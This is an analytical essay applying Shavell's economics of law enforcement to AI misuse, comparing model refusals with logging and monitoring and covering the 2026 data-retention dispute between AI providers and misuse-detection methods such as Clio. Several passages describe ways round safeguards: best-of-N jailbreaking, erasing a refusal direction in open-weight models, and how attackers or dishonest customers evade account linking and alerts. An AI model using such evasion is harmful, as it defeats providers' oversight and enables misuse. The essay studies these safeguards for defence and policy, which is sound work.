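Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared two kinds of policing in *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law*. Specific enforcement looks for one kind of offence, while general enforcement, such as a policeman on the beat, may detect any kind. The best penalties are extreme for every offence if all enforcement is specific, but if it is all general, they are low for minor acts and rise with the harm. A provider's monitoring is mostly general, because one search of the records can reveal fraud, stalking or a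 planned break-in. By Shavell's reasoning, a provider that watches closely enough to catch serious offenders can punish petty ones mildly.

### Before the act, after the act, after the harm

Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classified legal methods by the type of sanction, the stage at which someone takes action, and who takes it. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, sets out the stages in more detail. Each has a rough counterpart in AI misuse:

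| Stage | Shavell's example | Counterpart in AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Before the act | A fence keeps polluters away from a reservoir | The model refuses to write an exploit |
| After the act, whether or not harm follows | A hotel without sprinklers pays a fine | The provider bans a user who asked for exploits and targets |
| After the harm | An injured person sues the driver who hit him | The victim of a break-in sues the thief |

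The stages overlap once a project has several steps. Shavell mentions a man who brandishes a gun and then fires it. If the police disarm him before he fires, they prevent the shot on the evidence of the earlier act, though they have not yet punished him for it. A provider that intercepts a thief when he asks for targets does the same, with more evidence than it had at his first request.

Penalising dangerous acts can also deter people who have too little money to be deterred by penalties for harm. In Shavell's example, an act gives a person a benefit of 50 but has a 10 per cent chance of causing 1,000 of harm. The expected harm is 100, which is more than the benefit, so the act is worth deterring. If he pays only when harm occurs, the penalty deters him only if he has at least 500 to lose, since 10 per cent of 500 is 50. A penalty of 100 for every act deters him if he has at least 50.

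Someone must judge which acts are dangerous before any harm has occurred, and this can be difficult. Shavell observes that fire regulators require sprinklers, whose value is easy to assess, but seldom tell a hotel how much wood it may store in the basement. A request to attack a list of strangers' computers is easy to judge, but a request to look for flaws in some code is much harder, and a provider that penalised such requests would punish a great many programmers.

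### Who knows the risk

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) narrows the choice to two methods, liability for harm and safety rules that apply beforehand. He says the choice depends on four things: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether whoever caused the harm could pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to administer.

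Punishment afterwards works better when the person being regulated knows more than the authority. A user knows why he wants a list of security flaws and the provider doesn't, but if he uses it to break in, his purpose becomes clear. If the authority knows more, earlier action is better, because the threat of punishment can't deter people who don't realise they are doing anything dangerous. Shavell's example is an insecticide that only the state knows to cause cancer. He adds that the state could tell people about the danger instead, if that is easy to do. A language model can do it very easily. Someone who asks how to mix two cleaning products, unaware that they give off a poisonous gas, needs a warning more than a refusal.

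Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts this into mathematics. Each party spends x on care, which lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that does harm h. The ideal level of care minimises

x + p(x) × h.

Each party knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how this varies across the population, so it has to set one standard for everyone. The best single standard is the level of care that would be ideal for an averagely dangerous party. Safer parties then take more care than they should, and more dangerous ones take less. A refusal rule has the same problem if the provider can't tell its users apart, since it restricts the programmer too much and the thief too little.

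Liability lets each party adjust to his own circumstances, but it weakens the incentive. If a party has assets of y and victims sue with probability q, he minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is whichever is smaller, the harm or his assets. To take invented numbers, a firm that could do $10 million of harm, owns $1 million and expects a lawsuit half the time will take as much care as if the harm were $500,000. That is a twentieth of the true figure.

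Shavell proves that regulation beats liability when the chance of being sued or the parties' assets are low enough, or when the parties are so alike that one standard suits nearly all of them. If liability still gives parties some incentive to take care, using both is best. The regulatory standard can then be lower than it would be under regulation alone, because the threat of a lawsuit makes the more dangerous parties take extra care. If liability gives them almost no incentive, adding it changes nothing, and the standard must be the same as under regulation alone.

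The model describes careless people, not deliberate wrongdoers such as thieves, so its equations don't transfer exactly, but its result about lowering the standard probably does. That result suggests that a provider can refuse less in areas where the law reliably holds misusers accountable, such as harassment by a known person. In other areas, keeping records doesn't justify refusing less.

### The judgment-proof problem

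A culprit is judgment-proof if he has too little money to pay for the harm he causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. He will treat the liability exactly as he would one of $30,000. Large firms can be judgment-proof too. An electric company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can't lose more than it has.

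Such people have little reason to buy insurance either. If the man with $30,000 bought full coverage, 70% of his premium would pay for losses his victims would otherwise bear.

Most of the remedies Shavell considers fit users of AI badly. The state could make insurance compulsory, but fully insured people may take less care if the insurer can't observe them, and courts may refuse to enforce insurance that covers conduct against public policy. A minimum wealth requirement would exclude many harmless people and, for a chatbot, nearly all students. Prison can deter people who have no money, but it is expensive, and the police have to find the offenders first. The law could also extend liability to a wealthier party with some control over the culprit, which is the reasoning behind lawsuits against AI companies. Direct safety regulation most resembles refusal. It doesn't depend on the culprit's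 wealth, though Shavell warns that it is only as good as the regulator's knowledge.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* criticises the habit of lumping together culprits who can't pay and culprits who get away. If one culprit in ten gets caught, a tenfold penalty can make up for the missed cases when culprits can pay, but it achieves nothing when they have no money. A thief with a stolen card and an empty bank account presents both problems, and identity checks would solve only the problem of catching him. Some offenders would not be deterred by any penalty, even if they were rich and certain to be caught.

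### What it costs to run each method

Prevention is sometimes much cheaper than punishment. In his 2003 chapter, Shavell gives the example of a reservoir, where a fence can cost much less than guards who watch for polluters. But he notes that society fines bad drivers because putting a police officer in every car to stop them would be absurdly expensive.

Software has changed that comparison. A classifier that reads every prompt is much like an officer in every car, and providers already run such classifiers. The main loss from refusal is now the value of the answers that honest users don't get. Shavell's measure of welfare includes that loss, since it counts the benefits people get from their acts as well as the harm and the cost of enforcement.

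Liability has traditionally been cheap because courts hear only the cases in which somebody was hurt. Shavell guesses that courts would hear at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to judge all behaviour that might cause an accident. A provider that wants to intercept misuse can't save money this way, because it has to examine everybody's requests, nearly all of them harmless.

Punishing AI misuse afterwards can't rely on victims to identify the culprit and come forward. The victim of a car accident usually knows who hit him, and the prospect of damages gives him a reason to report it. When victims can't identify the culprit, Shavell expects that a large organisation with trained investigators will have to. In AI misuse, the provider holds the best evidence, but it has suffered no loss, and a report may reveal that its model helped. Shavell notes that witnesses generally have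 weaker motives to report than victims, and suggests greater use of rewards.

### A comparison on invented figures

In a rough example with invented figures, 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are malicious. Refusal stops 90 of them but also wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the legitimate requests, which costs about $1 million at a loss of $20 each. The after-the-fact approach blocks nobody and stops 60 misuses, by interception or deterrence.

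Refusal therefore prevents 30 more misuses for $1 million, and it is the better choice if each misuse does more than about $33,000 of harm. Monitoring costs money too, which lowers the threshold. In general,

threshold = (cost of wrongful refusals − cost of monitoring) ÷ (extra misuses that refusal stops).

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Harm per misuse above which refusal wins |
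|---|---|
| Original figures, with free monitoring | $33,000 |
| Monitoring costs $300,000 | $23,000 |
| Refusal wrongly blocks 1 per cent | $6,700 |
| Each wrongful refusal costs $200 | $333,000 |
| The after-the-fact approach stops 80 misuses | $100,000 |
| Only 10 requests are malicious, and each method stops the same share | $333,000 |

The highest threshold in this table is fifty times the lowest, and few of the inputs are public. If wrongful refusals fell by 85 per cent, as Fable 5's biology fallbacks did, and the classifier still caught as many attacks, the threshold would drop to about $5,000. More accurate refusals make refusing worthwhile for smaller harms, so better classifiers do not necessarily strengthen the case for the after-the-fact approach.

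Average harm can also make refusing every request seem justified when refusing one group would prevent most of the harm. Suppose 99 of the 100 misuses would do $1,000 of harm each and the last would do $10 million, for an average of about $101,000. If the last one belongs to a recognisable group of 10,000 requests, say in virology, the provider could refuse that whole group at a cost of about $200,000, or $20 per request, and answer everything else. This is roughly the reasoning behind blocking by topic. It fails if refusals cost the people in that group far more than $20 each, as they surely would a virologist who loses the use of the best model.

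Using both methods stops more misuse than using either alone. If monitoring catches 60 per cent of the misuses that get past refusals, it stops 6 of the remaining 10. At a cost of $300,000, it pays for itself if each misuse would do more than $50,000 of harm. The 60 per cent figure is probably optimistic, because people who can get past a refusal are likely to be better at hiding too.

The calculation also counts every stopped request as a prevented harm, although some refused attackers will get the answer from another model and some banned users will still cause harm with what they have already learned. The calculation leaves out the privacy that users lose through monitoring. Compensation would not change the totals much, because damages move the loss from the victim to somebody else without undoing it.

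### Making an offence impossible

Legal scholars have debated whether the state should make some crimes impossible to commit. Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, gives the example of a system then in development that would keep a car from starting if the driver was drunk. Rich sees a fundamental difference between telling people they "shouldn't" do something, as ordinary law does, and ensuring that they "can't", because criminal justice normally assumes that people choose freely and punishes bad choices.

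Earlier writers had worried less about making crime impossible. Edward Cheng, in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior* (2006), favoured laws that change the conditions in which people act over laws that merely forbid. Rich reports that Cheng dismissed worries about privacy because he thought society should care less about individual rights and more about general welfare. Danny Rosenthal, in *Assessing Digital Preemption* (2011), saw impossibility as only a stronger version of familiar measures such as steering locks, which make car theft harder. Rich replies that a steering lock still works by persuading a thief that the theft isn't worth the trouble. AI refusals are often closer to steering locks, because a user who can rephrase the request or switch to another model may or may not give up.

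Christina Mulligan, in *Perfect Enforcement of Law* (2008), distinguished perfect prevention, perfect surveillance and perfect correction. Rich complains that she then failed to consider them separately. The complaint is serious for AI, because a provider that replaces refusal with complete records is exchanging perfect prevention for perfect surveillance. Both are technical systems that apply to every user, and a person who objects to prevention as oppressive may not like surveillance any better.

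Rich's definition covers only what governments require, so a company's voluntary refusals fall outside it. He limits it this way because government action raises constitutional questions and threatens liberty more than private action does, and because only a mandate can make a measure universal. If each homeowner decides whether to put bars on the windows, some won't, and burglars will still find a way in. The same problem arises if one AI company refuses and another doesn't. Rosenthal's definition fits AI refusals much better because it includes private parties that program a device to prevent illegal or otherwise undesirable conduct.

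Several of the drawbacks Rich lists do apply to companies. Preventive technology can block crimes that do some good, and it can stifle discussion of the underlying rules. Pattison and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the first point, because the models they tested usually failed to help people get round plainly bad rules. Prevention also carries a political risk. In the 1970s American regulators briefly required that new cars not start until the driver had fastened the seatbelt, and the public outcry led Congress to forbid such a requirement.

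Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* summarises a newspaper article in which Rich accepts perfect prevention for strict-liability crimes, which require no guilty intention, but thinks that for most others the threat to freedom of thought is too great. The distinction is useful for AI even without his argument about thought. A sensor can measure alcohol whatever the driver intends, but whether a request for a list of flaws is part of a crime depends entirely on intention, which a classifier has to estimate. Intention is much less uncertain when someone requests a complete recipe for a nerve agent, because so few people have a legitimate use for one.

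### Defences outside the model

Some critics of refusal would rely mainly on other protections. Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies unless those who want to restrict them can make a strong case that serious harm will follow. He argued that society can deal with most problems as they arise, through lawsuits, consumer-protection law, education and gradual adaptation. His argument depends on mistakes being correctable.

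In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or for phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords). The text may be identical, and the harmful part is often a link or attachment that the model doesn't have access to. Email services and web browsers do have access to it, and they already block a great deal of phishing written by humans. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mainly be downstream of the model, where the attack takes place.

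The case for stopping phishing at the inbox is persuasive. An email filter works whichever model wrote the message, including an open-weight model that no provider can monitor. Shavell's reasoning that society should act where information is best and costs are lowest also favors the inbox. Refusing to write persuasive emails would burden honest salespeople and do little to stop criminals who can write their own.

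The argument is weaker where downstream defences are slow or missing. After a software company fixes a flaw, an attacker with a working exploit can still use it against customers who haven't installed the fix. No filter keeps people from breathing in a new virus, and vaccines take months. Screening orders for synthetic DNA helps only if the attacker has to buy from a company that does it. In such cases the provider may be able to stop the harm at the lowest cost, even though it knows less about the user than it would like. Relying on downstream defence also leaves hospitals and small firms to pay costs that a company's product has increased, and many of them already defend themselves badly.

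Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context also weakens part of the case for reviewing logs afterwards. If a model can't tell a phishing email from an advertisement, an investigator who reads only the same text in a log can't either. The investigator can judge better than the model only when the records also include information such as earlier and later requests, the account that made them, or a complaint from a recipient.

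## Keeping records of what users do

Logging means storing prompts, answers and account details so someone can examine them later. A single request for a list of security flaws is as ambiguous in a log as it was when the model received it, so a useful log has to link it to the same person's other requests. Logs may also contain a bank's trading plans or a hospital's patient notes, and in 2026 AI companies and their business customers argued about who should keep the logs.

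### What a useful log holds

By default, OpenAI creates abuse-monitoring logs when businesses use its API, which lets them build its models into their own software. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, these logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier results. An investigator can use those results to look for accounts with many borderline requests instead of rereading everything.

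If the model works as an agent, using tools by itself, the log should also include its actions. A user may type just "carry on" while the model runs a hundred commands on somebody else's server, and only the commands show what it attacked and how far it got. The model's reasoning, the notes it writes before it answers, can also help. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the safety records in Anthropic's newest monitoring system may include this reasoning.

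Account, payment and network data can connect requests that one person makes under several names. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, a third-party summary, lists device identifiers, usage patterns and payment information among the data that Anthropic collects from users of its Claude website. Two accounts that share a bank card and a device probably belong to the same person, but accounts that share only an internet address may belong to colleagues in one office. These records are less useful against a careful attacker, who uses a different stolen card for each account and hides his internet address.

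### How long it lasts and who may read it

OpenAI normally deletes its abuse-monitoring logs within 30 days, and Anthropic's minimum retention period for models such as Fable 5 is also 30 days. If a thief spreads his requests evenly over three months, a 30-day log will never contain more than about a third of them. The provider can keep more if it notices something early. Anthropic may hold content it has flagged for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Courts can also extend the period, as one did in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit when it ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted.

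Software does most of the reading, but approved reviewers at Anthropic can also read flagged conversations through a process that records their access. Such a record discourages employees from browsing out of curiosity and lets an auditor check who opened what. Some business customers can also monitor access themselves by supplying the encryption key that protects their data. The customer's cloud company then records every operation Anthropic performs with the key, according to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*

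A record of access doesn't prove that the log is unchanged, which matters if the police or a court are to rely on it. A common technique gives each entry a short fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later edits or removes an entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match. The technique reveals only later changes to the log, and can't show who was typing when the model received the request.

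### The dispute over zero data retention

Zero data retention is a provider's promise to business customers not to keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering it for Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable 5. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the 30-day retention rule applied on every platform that offered these models. Anthropic said that data from customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud stayed in that cloud. Microsoft customers with zero data retention had to open a separate subscription.

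Anthropic wanted to use the log to detect attacks such as "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. Without a record of the earlier attempts, each new one looks like an isolated request.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models with secret questions, also refused to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored the questions. A company that lets another firm hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Anthropic conceded in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called the rule essential, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

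OpenAI did not follow. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) promised to keep offering zero data retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related requests without showing their content to OpenAI's staff. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access and which security tools might notice it in another. Each conversation could be ordinary research, but together they suggest an attack. The Wall Street Journal read the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

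Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that somebody had to keep a record. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. In his view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case records and the provider to keep only the alert.

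Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's position within two weeks. On 1 September, its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets a business keep the 30-day record in its own cloud account. More than 100 customers helped design it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, eight members of an association of large American financial firms had spent months working on the conditions for using such models inside a major bank, including when a human may look at the data.

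Anthropic also offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. That fits badly with its statement in August that retention was essential. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the exemption applies only to customers' internal business applications and the real-time classifiers keep running, so the company may have judged that a few months without logs were safe for customers it had vetted. It may also have feared losing those customers to OpenAI.

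OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing to customers in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Its developer documentation now refers to the technical white paper it had promised. Anthropic, which had published a white paper on its June policy, opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a public beta on 23 November. Eligible customers can use it on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Microsoft's will follow. Neither system covers consumer chatbot accounts, where the provider still holds the log.

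### How the two systems work

OpenAI offers Private Safety Processing in two forms, which differ mainly in where the content sits.

| Step | OpenAI, customer's storage | OpenAI, OpenAI's storage | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where content sits | Storage the customer controls | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | The customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer controls the encrypted storage | The customer, according to the August preview | The customer |
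| What software reads | Related requests and answers | Related requests and answers | A rolling window of prompts and answers |
| What the provider learns | Category and severity of the alert | Category and severity of the alert | An alert without prompts or answers |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer | The customer, who reports back |

In the August preview, OpenAI said customers would hold the keys even to content on its own infrastructure, and that its staff would have no copy. In its November documentation, OpenAI calls this option Private Retention and promises encryption and no human review unless the law requires it, but does not mention customer keys. This matters because a company that holds the keys can change its mind about who reads the data. OpenAI also reserves the right to replace zero data retention with Private Retention for particular customers and models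 after written notice.

Anthropic's software searches the stored data for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen passwords. The cloud company runs it in occasional 15-minute scans, as Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. If the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the relevant transcripts.

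News reports differ on what the customer's investigators can then see. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts. Exame reports that the Safety Case leaves out the original prompts and answers, and that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Both accounts could be right if the team uses the identification numbers to find the conversations in the customer's ordinary business records. A customer that keeps no such records would have very little to investigate.

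On Anthropic's own platform, the beta covers requests through the main programming interface but does not automatically cover data that other features store, such as uploaded files, batch job results and the sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. OpenAI makes one exception to all its promises, including zero data retention. It scans images that customers submit and keeps for manual review any that may show child sexual abuse, because American law requires it to report such material.

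### Software still reads what staff cannot

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that a provider's systems may still be able to see data that its employees can't. To search the data, the provider's own software has to unlock and read it, wherever it is stored. This is true of both systems and of any other system that looks for patterns in what people wrote.

How much the objection matters depends on what the customer fears. A law firm worried about a curious employee at the provider gains substantial protection, because an alert that names only a type of harm reveals nothing about the firm's clients. A firm worried that the provider will quietly widen the search gains much less. An update could make the software look for something other than exploits, and the key log would record only that the software had used the key. The customer can withdraw the key, but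 would then presumably lose access to the model.

The model has to process every prompt, so under zero data retention the provider's machines still receive the content but don't store it. The new systems keep a copy for weeks, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand. Keeping each customer's copy in that customer's own cloud reduces the damage from a break-in at the provider, since one theft no longer exposes every customer.

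Engineers can narrow the remaining gap with confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the hardware decrypts and processes data out of view of even the machine's operator. Through remote attestation, the hardware sends a signed statement identifying the program it is running, and the customer's computer checks this statement before releasing any data. The statement changes if the program does. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work in this area, argues in his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods give stronger guarantees than a written policy. He also lists open problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Customers have to check the program again after each update, and an appeal is hard to decide when nobody at the provider can read the disputed conversation.

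According to DeepLearning.AI, as of early September neither company had published an independent audit or explained exactly what its software treats as a cyberattack. Without those criteria, an honest security firm can't predict which of its requests will raise an alert.

### When the customer is the misuser

Leaving the investigation to the customer works well if the culprit is someone other than the customer. Anthropic has seen cases in which attackers used stolen logins from business customers. If a thief uses a bank employee's account to plan a break-in, the bank will want to stop him, and it knows things that Anthropic doesn't, such as whether the employee was on holiday that week. The bank has the same motive and better information if the culprit is a dishonest employee. In Shavell's terms, the party with the best information is the one enforcing the rules.

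If the customer itself is dishonest, it can learn from the alert which conversations were flagged, then change its methods or move elsewhere. The provider learns only the type of harm and must decide, without reading the conversations, whether to close the account. Closing it because of a false alarm could cut a legitimate business off from software it depends on. OpenAI lets the customer appeal by sharing the content, but an honest firm may be forbidden to share it.

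As a stronger measure, OpenAI can place a customer under "Safety Retention" if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. This allows it to keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to honest companies but also warns dishonest ones. Safety Retention can therefore deter or disrupt a dishonest customer, but it is a poor way to collect evidence against them.

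Both providers also choose which customers may hold their own logs. OpenAI requires prior approval for zero data retention, and Anthropic restricts its beta to eligible organisations. This selection probably prevents more misuse by customers than the alerts do. A large bank is easy to identify and has a great deal to lose, so the threat of a later penalty deters it much more than it deters an anonymous user with a stolen card. A small company that sells an AI product to the public is a harder case, because OpenAI makes such customers responsible for their users' conduct, but a start-up may have nobody to investigate an alert. Gogia commented that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it.

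Storing data in many separate places also makes it harder to follow one attacker across several customers. Abdullahi mentions an operation that targeted about 50 organisations, described in an Anthropic report in September. The attackers divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. If such a group used logins from five companies, each company's storage would hold about a fifth of the evidence. The provider's staff could compare the five alerts, but they could not compare the five sets of prompts, as they could when Anthropic held the data itself.

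### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace dangerous malfunctions and monitor how the system works. Providers of these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, much longer than the 30 days in the dispute over Claude. But the logs need not contain every prompt, so the Act would not oblige a provider to record what the thief asked.

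High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants, assess people's credit or serve as safety components in products such as medical devices. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone could misuse it. If an employer builds a tool on Claude to sort job applications, the logging duty covers that tool.

The duty was due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has since postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents. That would be hard to do without some records, but the Act sets no period for keeping users' prompts. European data-protection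 law favours keeping less data, and The Next Web describes retention by the provider as awkward to approve under it.

### Where the provider has no record

In an end-to-end encrypted messaging service, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company can't search its contents. A language model has to read a message to answer it, but a provider can offer nearly the same privacy by running the model inside sealed hardware. OpenAI began testing such a service, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers in November. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), prompts and answers stay hidden from the company even during processing. Apple handles Siri's cloud requests in a similar way.

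A model in sealed hardware can still refuse, and a classifier can run beside it, but the provider can no longer review what users did. OpenAI pairs Private Inference with Private Safety Processing, so a record may still exist in the customer's storage. If such a service kept no record at all, refusal would be almost the only safeguard the provider had left, and the provider would have reason to make the model refuse more.

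The provider of an open-weight model can't rely on either logs or refusals. A hosting company could keep logs, but a user can choose one that doesn't, or run the model himself. Anyone who has the model's files can also remove the refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models and found that a single pattern of internal activity controlled refusal in each one. When they erased it, the models answered harmful requests and lost little of their other ability.

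How much this undermines a provider's logs depends on how far open models trail closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models lagged by about three months on average. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. In September 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the index, while Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). A general index doesn't measure how far open models trail at writing exploits, and a thief needs only a model good enough for his target.

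The existence of open models gives a provider one reason to answer borderline requests. If Claude refuses to give a thief a list of flaws, he may turn to a model that keeps no log, whereas answering him leaves a record, and he may come back for the next step. But the provider has then given him its best help, so answering him is reasonable only if somebody finds the record among millions of similar requests before he breaks in.

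## Finding misuse in the records

Monitoring means examining use, live or from logs, for signs of misuse. Since software does most of the reading and employees check what it flags, some false alarms are tolerable. But each one takes up a reviewer's time and exposes an innocent user's conversation to a stranger.

### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI's April 2026 statement *Our commitment to community safety* describes how the company looks for misuse of ChatGPT. Automated systems scan what users write and how they use their accounts. These systems include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. When one of them flags an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer examines the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant behaviour over time. OpenAI explains that software may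 detect a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance.

The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer review. If the offence warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately, along with any others the same person holds, and the user can appeal. OpenAI investigates more deeply a small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm, rating the risk against structured criteria, and can report them to the police. OpenAI did not say how many conversations its software flags, how many flags the reviewers dismiss or how many appeals succeed.

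Even a whole conversation may not reveal what a user intends. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim they meant harm. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called this kind of case "an incredibly nuanced situation", according to The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*.

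Anthropic banned them anyway, because it had firmer evidence that they had evaded its ban on users from their countries and tried to hide the purpose of their work. Such conduct is much easier to establish than intent, so it gives a provider practical grounds for closing an account. But a harmless vaccine researcher in one of those countries would also break the regional rule by using Claude, so the rule does little to separate dangerous users from safe ones.

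### Harmless requests that add up

Another user in Anthropic's report was buying equipment for Russian government and defence customers. The user asked Claude for help with price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, requests that Anthropic described as "individually mundane". But the user's briefings to a director explained that the purchases were a way to get around European trade controls. A reviewer who saw only a request for a quote would have had no reason to stop it.

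Sometimes misuse is visible only when accounts are compared. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single attempt to copy its model through distillation, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). The activity on any one of those accounts might have looked like heavy but legitimate use.

Besides shared bank cards and devices, investigators can use similarities in what people write and evidence from outside the log to connect accounts. Anthropic's investigators traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one Claude account because the sites used the same hosting. The account belonged to a French advertising agency that had used Claude to write and rewrite political stories, apparently for paying clients. On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Nobody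 could have spotted this pattern from a single prompt, because rewriting a news story is an ordinary request.

Grouping records can also mislead. One account in the biology cases belonged to an unauthorised reseller, who within days passed on tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Only one of them had asked Claude to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. A reviewer who thought the account belonged to one person would have attributed that customer's interest in viruses to all the others. Determined users also try to avoid detection, so the links a provider finds are more likely to lead to careless offenders than careful ones.

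### Clio

Searching for known kinds of misuse is easier than searching for kinds nobody has thought of. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for the second task. Clio first has a model summarise each conversation, for instance by stating what the user wanted done, while leaving out private details. It then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, groups the embeddings into clusters. Another model reads a sample from each cluster and gives the cluster a title and a description, and the system arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse.

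The analyst might see a large cluster of requests for formulaic web articles, but not who asked for them. To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. Another model then reads the cluster descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information left in a test on 5,000 conversations.

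In a test on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, Clio identified the right category 94 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, Clio could summarise and sort 100 million conversations for roughly $49,000, a small expense for a large provider.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it removes some of the privacy protections. It keeps small clusters, skips the final privacy check and can link the results to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff may see them. The change is hard to avoid, because a handful of attackers would form the kind of small cluster that Clio discards when Anthropic is studying general use, and investigators have to trace a pattern to a person to stop them.

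In one safety run of Clio, Anthropic found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. It also used Clio to find a set of accounts that shared the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and several that were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic also ran Clio after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, and before that year's American elections. Most of the election activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic forbids.

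These finds suggest that clustering is good at catching spammers and resellers, who produce many similar conversations. A lone thief with one target may produce only a few. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent. They treat a cluster as a lead for further investigation, and Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone.

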